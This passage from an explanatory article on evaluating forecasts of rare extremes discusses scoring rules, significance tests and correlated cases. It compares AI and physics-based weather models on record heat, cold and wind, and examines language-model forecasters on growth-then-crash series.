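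A simple precaution is to report the result both with and without the case where the two scores differ most. Suppose forecaster A beats forecaster B by $2 on each of 999 cases and loses by $3,000 on the last. B is ahead by about $1 a case overall, but without the last case A is ahead by $2 a case. The evaluator should then say that the ranking depends on one event. The result without that case should not be treated as a correction, because always discarding the largest loss would reward forecasters for ignoring disasters.

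### Why one heatwave is not a thousand cases

The arithmetic so far assumes independent cases, but extreme events often affect many places and days at once. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores weather models on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. A thousand such points cover roughly the area of France, which a single heatwave can fill. If a model misses the heatwave, it will probably miss it at most of those points for the same reason. The paper also uses 708 forecast start times in one year, mostly 12 hours apart, so many consecutive forecasts cover the same weather.

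*GYROval* (2026) applies a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish to measure the effect of correlated scores in tests of language models. If n cases belong to one group and any two of their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent cases. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of cases.

| Correlation between grid points | Effective cases from 1,000 grid points |
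|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Making the grid finer can't raise the effective number of cases above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between grid points. At a correlation of 0.5, a million grid points give about as much information as two independent cases.

The evaluator should therefore treat the event as the unit. They can add up the score differences within each heatwave and measure how much these totals vary between heatwaves. Or they can resample the data in blocks of consecutive days, which keeps each heatwave mostly intact. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) use such blocks for the uncertainty ranges in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, and warn that individual events strongly affect the results at single grid points.

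Questions for language models can cluster in the same way. Twenty questions about one war or one bank failure may all depend on the same development. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups and count a group of perfectly correlated answers as one observation. But these corrections need many groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases. An evaluator with eight heatwaves has too few for either method.

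### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual way to check whether a difference in scores could be chance is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each case t, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's to get a difference d_t. The test statistic is

√n × (average of d_t) / σ̂

where σ̂ estimates how much the differences vary, with an allowance for correlation between nearby cases. If the forecasters are equally good and n is large enough, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

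The flat flood system had a slightly better average Brier score than the warning system. If we treat the days as independent, the test statistic for that difference is 0.8, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose the town runs the test on a single year with no floods and no warnings. The warning system gives 3% every day, so its penalty is higher by the same small amount each time. The differences don't vary, so σ̂ is zero and the statistic is infinite. The flat system therefore wins the test with complete confidence, although the year provided no evidence about which system would warn of a flood.

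Coelho shows that this problem persists when there are a few extreme events. If an outcome falls inside both forecasters' ranges, the usual score for ranges favours the narrower one by an amount the evaluator could calculate beforehand. Only a miss can reverse this. In simulations with two equally good forecasters, 250 cases and ranges meant to hold 99% of outcomes, the test wrongly favoured the narrower range 12% of the time, or 19% with heavier tails, compared with an intended rate of 2.5%. The error rate was at least twice the intended rate whenever the expected number of misses was below 25, and in some heavy-tailed simulations it was still that high with up to 63 expected misses. If 25 floods is also a reasonable minimum for the town, it needs about 60 years of data.

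The same bias appears in financial data. Coelho compared forecasts of large losses on seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, the length regulators use. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the remaining days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the test favoured the more cautious model. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error.

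Heavy tails cause a separate failure that more data does not fix. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated score differences that averaged zero in the long run, with about 90% of the extreme values on one side. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 71% at a tail index of 1.1 and 35% at 1.3. These rates hardly changed between 1,000 and 100,000 cases. The test worked reasonably well when extreme values were equally likely on both sides, so lopsidedness is a large part of the problem.

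Both papers replace the normal distribution with one estimated from the data. Coelho resamples the score differences many times, which kept the error at or below 3.6% in all but the smallest simulation. Frederiksen and colleagues recalculate the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data. At a tail index of 1.3, this reduced the error to 15% with 1,000 cases and 6% with 100,000, but at an index of 1.1 the error was still 50% with 1,000 cases.

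The correction can change the conclusion. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting large moves in the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar, over 6,333 days. Under the standard test, one sophisticated model was significantly better than the other nine methods. With the correction, simple forecasts from recent history were no longer significantly worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

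### Does weighting the tail help to tell forecasters apart?

A tail-weighted score measures what the town cares about, but it leaves out most of the differences between forecasts on ordinary days. Statisticians disagree about whether this makes it easier or harder to identify the better forecaster.

Lerch and colleagues argue for the ordinary log score using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. Suppose the evaluator must choose between two fully specified distributions, one of which is true. By the lemma, the most powerful test at any given rate of false alarms compares the probabilities of all the data under the two distributions, which is the same as comparing their total log scores. A weighted score discards some of this information, so a test based on it can't be more powerful.

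Their simulations support this. They drew data from a normal distribution and compared it with a heavier-tailed one, using samples large enough to expect five cases in the tail. When the tail began far from the center, the ordinary log score identified the normal distribution as the true one much more often than any weighted score did.

They then tried two forecasts that were both wrong, so the lemma no longer applied. The true distribution had a heavy upper tail. One forecast's tail was somewhat too light, and the other's was much too light. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores increasingly favored the worse forecast. Few of the 100 cases passed a high threshold, and when none does, the forecast that gives the tail the least probability scores best, as in the town's flood-free year. This is a strong reason not to set the threshold above nearly all the data.

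Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that the lemma applies to a different problem, choosing between two complete distributions. If the town cares only about water above three metres, a forecast that is right above three metres and wrong below is as good as one that is right everywhere. Each forecast then stands for the whole set of distributions that agree with it above three metres. Holzmann and Klar prove that, for choosing between two such sets, the censored likelihood score, which merges everything below the threshold into one outcome, gives the test with the best worst-case power. Their proof assumes independent cases and a one-sided test.

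In one of their simulations, the true distribution is normal. One forecast has the right upper tail but too heavy a lower tail, and the other has the right lower tail but too heavy an upper tail. Ordinary scores treat the two as equally good and rank the first higher only about as often as chance would. Scores weighted towards the upper tail correctly rank it higher more often.

They also compared two models of Deutsche Bank's share returns over 1,525 days. The difference in ordinary log scores was not significant (statistic −0.39). On days with losses of at least 1%, the model with a lopsided distribution had the better censored score (statistic 2.38). This is modest evidence, because it is one of many comparisons in the paper and such losses were not rare, occurring on 30% of days.

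Both arguments are correct under their own assumptions. The ordinary log score is the better choice if one of the forecasts may be right everywhere, because ordinary days then provide information about the tail. But real forecasters are usually wrong somewhere, and one may be better on ordinary days while the other is better on floods. More data would then strengthen the ordinary score's support for the wrong system for the town. A weighted score is safer in that situation if enough cases pass the threshold.

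### Testing more high-stakes cases without distorting the result

Sometimes the high-stakes cases exist but checking them is expensive, for example because an expert must read each of an AI system's answers. The evaluator can then test a larger share of those cases and correct for it afterwards:

1. Divide the cases into groups by features known before the outcome, such as the amount of money at stake.
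2. Count all the cases in each group.
3. Draw cases at random within each group, and score them.
4. Multiply each group's average score by the number of cases in the whole group, add up the results and divide by the total number of cases.

Suppose there are 10,000 routine cases and 200 high-stakes ones, and the evaluator can check only 200 cases in total. A simple random sample would include about four high-stakes cases. If the evaluator instead draws 100 from each group, each routine case in the sample represents 100 cases and each high-stakes case represents two.

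| Average penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 routine cases | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 high-stakes cases | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All cases, weighted back | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| All cases, weights dropped | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Weighted back, high-stakes cases count 20 times | 0.100 | 0.086 |

For model A, the correct average is (10,000 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.30) / 10,200, or 0.025. Without the weights, the average is six times too high and model B appears to be better. Dropping the weights has the same effect as counting every high-stakes case 50 times, and the 50 comes only from the sample sizes.

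The evaluator may well want high-stakes cases to count for more, but should choose their weight separately and in advance. Model B is the better choice if a high-stakes case matters more than ten times as much as a routine one. This extra weight doesn't reward exaggeration, because the groups depend only on features known beforehand.

The weight also determines how many cases to draw from each group. The classical rule, described in *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026), makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for routine cases and 0.4 for high-stakes ones, the best split for a plain average is 185 routine cases and 15 high-stakes ones. If each high-stakes case counts 20 times as much as a routine one, the best split is 77 and 123. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through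 Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that poor estimates of the standard deviations can remove the rule's benefit.

The features don't have to predict the stakes perfectly. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. But every case must have some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see forbidden content. The system mostly samples items with many views and high risk scores, but it sets a minimum so that items with low scores can also enter the sample.

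Their system also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items. In the example above, a single disaster with a penalty of 1 among the sampled routine cases would count as 100 disasters and add almost 0.01 to the overall average, more than a third of model A's total. The evaluator should check such a case carefully and, as with heavy-tailed losses, report the result both with and without it.

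Oversampling makes better use of a limited budget for checking cases, but it can't add floods to the record. If the outcomes are already known and scoring is cheap, the town should simply use every day it has. (A later section covers importance sampling, which looks for rare failures among the outputs a model could produce.)

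## Comparing AI and physics-based weather models on record heat, cold and wind

A single year of global weather forecasts contains many thousands of local records, so weather is a good field for studying these choices. There is also a public dispute over whether AI or physics-based models forecast records better. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which hold even in unprecedented weather. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might do badly beyond the range of that data.

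Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, found AI models slightly better than the leading physics-based model on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied even more extreme, record-breaking events and found that physics-based models did better.

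### The case against the AI models

Zhang and colleagues called a temperature a heat record if it exceeded every value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and they defined cold and wind records the same way. Counting each grid point and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 on land outside Antarctica.

The researchers compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. On the records alone, HRES did better for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The further an event went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*,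 Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Sebastian Engelke, another member of the team, concluded in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that scoring only the records creates the forecaster's dilemma, so they added other checks. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down and counted how many records it caught and how many of its forecast records came true. HRES caught more records at the same reliability. The researchers also compared HRES with GraphCast only on cases where both forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though this check leaves out every record that either model missed.

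### One year of forecasts, three rankings

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, published a comparison designed to find out why the studies disagreed. They tested HRES against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. They started all four models from the same estimate of the weather and checked them against the same data. A record again meant a value outside the 1979–2017 range for that place and month.

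| Score | Cases it uses | Result on records over land |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | Only those where a record fell | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind; Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | All | HRES much the worst at longer lead times; Aurora generally best |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | All | HRES best at short lead times; Aurora and GraphCast better for cold further ahead; Aurora best for heat at ten days; little difference for wind at long lead times |

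The forecasts are the same in every row, so the changes in ranking come only from the score. Counting the errors by type shows what each score responds to. The miss rate is the share of actual records that the model didn't forecast. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecast records that didn't happen. Frequency bias is the number of records forecast divided by the number that happened. For heat, the published rates work out as follows for every 1,000 actual records.

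| Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES forecasts about 50% more heat records than actually happen, while Aurora forecasts just over a third of the actual number. A score restricted to actual records uses only the "caught" and "missed" columns, so it leaves out the 990 false alarms.

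HRES catches 263 more records than Aurora and raises 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record caught. Someone who takes a precaution whenever the model forecasts a record should therefore prefer HRES if a miss does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is the case for precautions worth taking even when the probability of a record is below about 23%. Opening a cooling centre for the elderly probably qualifies, while closing every school in a region may not.

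HRES forecasts about the right number of cold and wind records, with frequency biases of 0.95 and 0.99. Aurora forecasts far too few, with biases of 0.45 and 0.15. It misses 90% of wind records, compared with 62% for HRES.

### Why models trained on squared error forecast few extremes

Developers usually train single-number AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, which can hide a substantial chance of a record. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C. The mean is 37.8 °C, so the best forecast under squared error is below the record.

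HRES is a single simulation of the future, and its forecasts vary about as much as real weather. This difference alone can produce the conflicting rankings, as an invented example shows. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 °C. One forecaster's predictions have the same distribution and a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes. When this forecaster predicts 10 °C above average, the outcome is on average only 8 °C above. A second forecaster multiplies each of the first's predicted departures from the seasonal average by 0.8, which gives the mean outcome for that prediction. The two forecasters therefore have the same information. An extreme day is one more than 10 °C above average, or about one day in 44.

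| Measure | Full-range forecaster | Shrunken forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all days | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Squared error, extreme days only | 14.7 | 24.4 |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| CRPS after recalibration | Equal | Equal |
| Frequency bias for extreme days | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Like HRES, the full-range forecaster wins by a wide margin on extreme days. It loses by a wide margin on the threshold-weighted error, as HRES does at longer lead times. Recalibration produces a tie because its result depends only on the order of the forecasts, which multiplying by 0.8 doesn't change.

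In the example, the errors also grow steadily with the size of the extreme, as they would if the forecasts had a ceiling, although neither set of forecasts has an upper limit. The shrunken forecasts are on average 3.6 °C too low on days that turn out 10 °C above average and 5.4 °C too low on days 15 °C above average. The shortfall of the full-range forecasts grows more slowly, from 2 to 3 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given forecast situation, even an ideal mean forecast underpredicts the outcomes above a cut-off, and that raising the cut-off can never reduce the average shortfall. The growing errors that Zhang's team found are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, though they don't rule one out.

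The threshold-weighted squared error may favour the AI models in turn. Reporting the mean gives the best expected score, and squared-error training teaches a model to do that, whereas HRES was not designed to. As explained earlier, the score also penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss on the other side of the threshold. False alarms make up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error for heat, compared with 19% of Aurora's. Biegert and colleagues warn that this score may not suit users for whom a miss is worse. Such users could ask for a high-quantile forecast, but neither HRES nor these AI models supply one.

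### Separating miscalibration from discrimination

To find out whether a poor score comes from miscalibration or from poor discrimination, an evaluator can recalibrate the forecasts and score them again:

1. Sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest.
2. Replace each forecast with the average outcome in cases with the same forecast. Wherever a higher forecast would get a lower figure than its neighbour, merge the two groups and give both the same average.
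3. Score the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones, and a constant forecast equal to the average of all outcomes.

Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score. For squared error in the example above, the constant forecast scores 25 and the recalibrated forecasts score 9, so both forecasters have a discrimination of 16. The full-range forecaster has a miscalibration of 1 and the shrunken forecaster has none.

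When Biegert and colleagues applied this to the threshold-weighted error, all four models had similar discrimination on records, with Pangu-Weather's consistently the lowest. Miscalibration differed much more. HRES's rose steeply with lead time and became far larger than any AI model's. Aurora's was generally the lowest. The models' forecasts therefore seem to contain similar information about coming records, and most of the disagreement between rankings comes from how each score treats different kinds of miscalibration. "Miscalibration" here means departing from the mean, so it is a fault in HRES only for users who want a mean forecast.

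The recalibrated CRPS extends the same idea to whole distributions. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, turn each model's single-number forecasts into distributions using what followed similar forecasts. The method requires that a higher forecast never gives a lower chance of exceeding any level. Among distributions that meet this condition, it picks those with the best average CRPS, which also have the best threshold-weighted CRPS. If a model forecasts 37 °C before most 41 °C days, recalibration gives it credit for the warning.

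On the 2020 forecasts, GraphCast beat HRES in this way for every variable, type of record and lead time tested. The team also looked at a lower threshold, the top 1% of historical values at each place. Across all places, variables and lead times, FuXi was best in 28% of comparisons, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

These scores measure only what a model could achieve, because the recalibration uses the same outcomes that it is then scored on. A forecasting service can recalibrate only on past outcomes, and this method gives probability only to values that appear in them. A new record therefore gets a probability of zero, whatever the model forecast. If a temperature beats the record by 2 °C, every recalibrated model gets the same 2 °C penalty, so the score doesn't show which forecast was better. In a trial with recalibration based on 2018 and 2019, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES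 in 2020 mostly stayed the same at the top 1% threshold, but the gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds. To use the information about records, a service would need a method that extrapolates, such as fitting a formula for the tail.

### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of comparing a mean with a single simulation, because both kinds of model then provide a distribution. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to struggle similarly with records, since they learn from the same historical data. Two studies published in October 2026 tested this by comparing AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for 2022.

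Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles: Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini (a small version of its GenCast model), ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They defined records relative to 1979–2021. The table gives the change in threshold-weighted CRPS compared with the physics-based ensemble, calculated over all cases.

| Type of record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four 18–34% better | All four 2–10% better |
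| Cold | All four 34–41% better | All four 9–17% better |
| Wind | Three 16–19% better, GenCast-mini 29% worse | The same three better, GenCast-mini worse |

If AI ensembles could not forecast values much beyond the old record, their advantage should disappear for records broken by a wide margin. To test this, the team raised the thresholds to two local standard deviations beyond the old record. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to 55–62%. All four also stayed ahead for cold at that lead time, by 20–42%. For wind ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell slightly behind the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead.

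The result for extreme heat is weak evidence that a model can forecast a heatwave worse than any before. Only 28 cases passed the extreme-heat threshold, many of them probably from the same few heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble gave such heat 8.3 times the probability that its actual frequency justified, so much of the AI ensembles' gain came from avoiding false alarms, which is useful but doesn't show that they can forecast unprecedented heat. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from cases where no record fell. The evidence from extreme cold is better. On the 203 cases that passed the extreme-cold threshold, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38 °C, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74 °C.

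Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles only on heat, but on a much finer grid. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for three days ahead, and the last gives the range over lead times from half a day to five days. The occurrence ratio is the number of records that happened divided by the number forecast.

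| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on records | Occurrence ratio for records | Records hotter than every simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | About 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The raw physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, and about two in five records were hotter than all 50 of its simulations. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than all 50 even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The statistical correction fixes most of these misses but forecasts too many records. The AI ensembles have clearly better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble, although it does as well as they do on misses alone.

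This study also helps explain why HRES does so well on actual records. When a heat record was broken, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. It therefore had a much smaller error on records than that average did, although both come from the same system. Ranking the two by their errors on records would suggest that a single simulation is better than the average of 50, when the average is generally the better forecast under squared error.

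### How the reference data can reverse a ranking

Nobody measures the temperature at every grid point, so evaluators score forecasts against an estimate that combines observations with a weather model. One common reference is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with a fixed version of ECMWF's model. Another is ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions that its HRES forecast starts from. Developers train most AI models on ERA5, then tune some of them to the operational analysis.

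Van Velthoven and colleagues took the 2020 heat records in ERA5 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each reference.

| Model | Typical error against ERA5 (°C) | Typical error against the operational analysis (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is the worst of the four models against ERA5 and the best against the operational analysis. The same reversal occurs for cold records and over all cases, so it has little to do with extremes. Over all cases, each model has smaller temperature errors against the data it started from than against the other reference. But for wind records, HRES has the smallest error against both references.

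In their main comparison, Zhang's team followed a common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This gives each model the reference that favours it, but the models are then scored against different targets and on different lists of records. The team also scored all the models against the operational analysis, and HRES still won on records, but that reference favours HRES.

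The reference datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 in 2020, but did worst of all the ensembles against the operational analysis.

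The team then scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The readings aren't fully independent of ERA5 and the operational analysis, which both use them, but neither AI model trained on them directly. These results are the best evidence in the dispute that the AI models' advantage on record heat is more than a good match to one reference.

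### What to fix in advance, and which conclusions hold

An evaluator should first decide what kind of forecast the users need, then compare only forecasts of that kind. Users who need probabilities should compare ensembles, while those who will act on a single number should choose a mean or a particular quantile and get it from every model. The consequences of misses and false alarms then determine the thresholds and weights. The score should include every case, even those where no extreme event occurred.

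The evaluator should score all models against the same reference, with station readings as a second check, and report both results if the ranking differs. It is also worth writing down in advance how to group cases from the same heatwave, because Biegert and colleagues' October comparison treats them as independent, which probably makes its confidence intervals too narrow.

The choice of region can reverse a result. When the same team added the oceans and Antarctica to their land results, HRES's frequency bias for heat fell from 1.52 to 0.36, so it went from forecasting too many records to forecasting too few. Aurora then beat HRES on heat records even under the outcome-weighted error. The global figure is of little use to a town, but an evaluator who chose the region after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

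The choice of record period also matters when testing extrapolation. Aurora's training data included 2018 to 2020, after the 1979–2017 record period, so it contained some events that broke those records. Global training data may also include similar heat in other places. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about forecasts beyond local records, a narrower claim than forecasting weather unlike anything in the training data.

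Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of score. The three single-number AI models in the October comparison forecast too few records of every type, on land and globally. A town that waited for one of them to forecast a record before acting would miss most records. Except for Pangu-Weather's, though, their forecasts separate record days from other days about as well as HRES does, so for heat, the town could act at a lower forecast temperature instead.

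For record heat, the operational AI ensembles beat ECMWF's 2022 ensemble on both the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS when judged against the operational analysis, and on the Brier score when judged against stations. The evidence for record cold also favours the AI ensembles but does not include a check against stations. The results for wind are inconclusive because the AI ensembles differ widely and HRES has the smallest errors on wind records that actually occurred, a measure that favours bolder forecasts. Each study covers only a year or two, and ECMWF has since improved its ensemble's resolution. The studies also don't establish which models are better for tropical cyclones or extreme rain, where a single year may contain too few events for the same kind of test.

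## Testing language-model forecasters on rare and extreme outcomes

Most tests of language models' forecasts use yes/no questions. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list the main metric of each major benchmark. Benchmarks on events, such as ForecastBench and FutureX, usually use the Brier score or accuracy, while the CRPS appears mainly in benchmarks on numerical series. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) argue in *Is Capability a Liability?* that scores on yes/no questions hide a serious fault in the most capable models.

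### Opposite rankings from the same forecasts

Merrill and colleagues used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations grow, trade and fight. They let the game's built-in AI play each game to turn 60, then gave the language models a written report on the state of the game. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's population or treasury at seven points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. For each quantity they gave five quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The researchers then continued the game and scored the forecasts with the CRPS. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

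The researchers also compared how 28 models ranked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, with how they ranked by forecasting score. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest. It was +0.45 on yes/no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score.

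The two kinds of question differ, so Merrill and colleagues also derived yes/no forecasts from the quantiles. For each quantity, they calculated the probability a model's forecast gave to an outcome above the median. On the four quantities that often decline during a game, the choice of score alone reversed the result. The Brier scores of the derived forecasts correlated with capability at +0.50, while the CRPS of the original forecasts correlated with it at −0.51.

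The errors are unlikely to come from misreading the reports. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, the June 2026 paper that describes the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger asked nine of the models about the state of the game at turn 60, and nearly all the answers were right.

### When growth stops

Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to quantities that grow faster and faster, then fall sharply. A treasury may grow faster every turn until a war empties it, and in 91% of games it fell by more than 40% from its peak. More capable models detect accelerating growth better and raise their upper estimates accordingly, so those estimates are far too high when the growth ends. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest for the 90% estimate, but barely changed for the 10% estimate.

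To test this explanation, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health intervention slows transmission. They gave the models 60 days of rising numbers, unlabeled, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they made series that grow in a straight line and then drop. They also used unlabeled historical data.

| Forecast | Correlation of capability with CRPS performance |
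|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

The measles data are the best historical evidence because the researchers did not pick out the severe seasons. They used 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and excluded only those with poor data or a peak below 50 cases. The null result for influenza fits the explanation, because flu outbreaks grow less explosively. But the researchers did not test cases where accelerating growth continues, so they have not shown that the break is necessary.

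Telling the models what the numbers were had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles at 20 weeks, adding one sentence identifying the series as data on a communicable disease changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, even though models asked directly about these episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Real users normally say what they want forecast, so the unlabelled tests probably exaggerate the problem for epidemics.

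### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

The models' upper estimates were usually too low, although the account so far suggests that capable models set them too high. On measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% estimates, averaged across models. In the game at the longest horizon, the figure was 61% for the quantities that often decline. The more capable models' upper estimates came closer to containing 90% of outcomes.

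A model can have better-calibrated upper estimates and still get a worse score. In an invented example, 200 people catch measles in the week of interest in nine of ten seasons, and 5,000 do in the tenth. The score for a 90% estimate is its pinball loss, the part of the CRPS that comes from one quantile. The loss is 0.9 for each case by which the estimate is too low and 0.1 for each case by which it is too high.

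| | Low model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% estimate in eight ordinary seasons | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% estimate in the ninth ordinary season | 100 | 100,000 |
| 90% estimate in the large outbreak | 100 | 4,000 |
| Share of outcomes below the estimate | 0% | 90% |
| Average loss | 522 | 1,152 |
| Average loss without the ninth season | 570 | 171 |
| Average loss on a log scale | 0.91 | 0.21 |

The bold model is much better in nine seasons out of ten, and exactly the right share of outcomes fall below its estimates, but one very large overshoot makes its average loss more than twice its rival's. Taking logarithms before scoring reverses the ranking and still rewards honest forecasts.

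Something similar happened with the real measles forecasts. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the best models at 16 weeks averaged around 400. Over 1,339 state-seasons, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would raise a model's average to 100,000. Ranking the models doesn't remove this problem, because the ranks are based on those averages. The result also depends on a few models of middling capability that forecast well. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer significant.

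This also explains how the Brier score and the CRPS can disagree sharply. Suppose a model's 75% estimate is 1,000 cases, its 90% estimate is 10 million, and 200 cases occur. At any threshold between those two estimates, the Brier penalty is at most 0.25², or about 0.06. But the CRPS adds up the penalties at nearly 10 million thresholds, for a total of about 325,000. Merrill and colleagues computed the Brier score for measles at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The reversal therefore comes mainly from higher thresholds, many of them far above any actual outcome.

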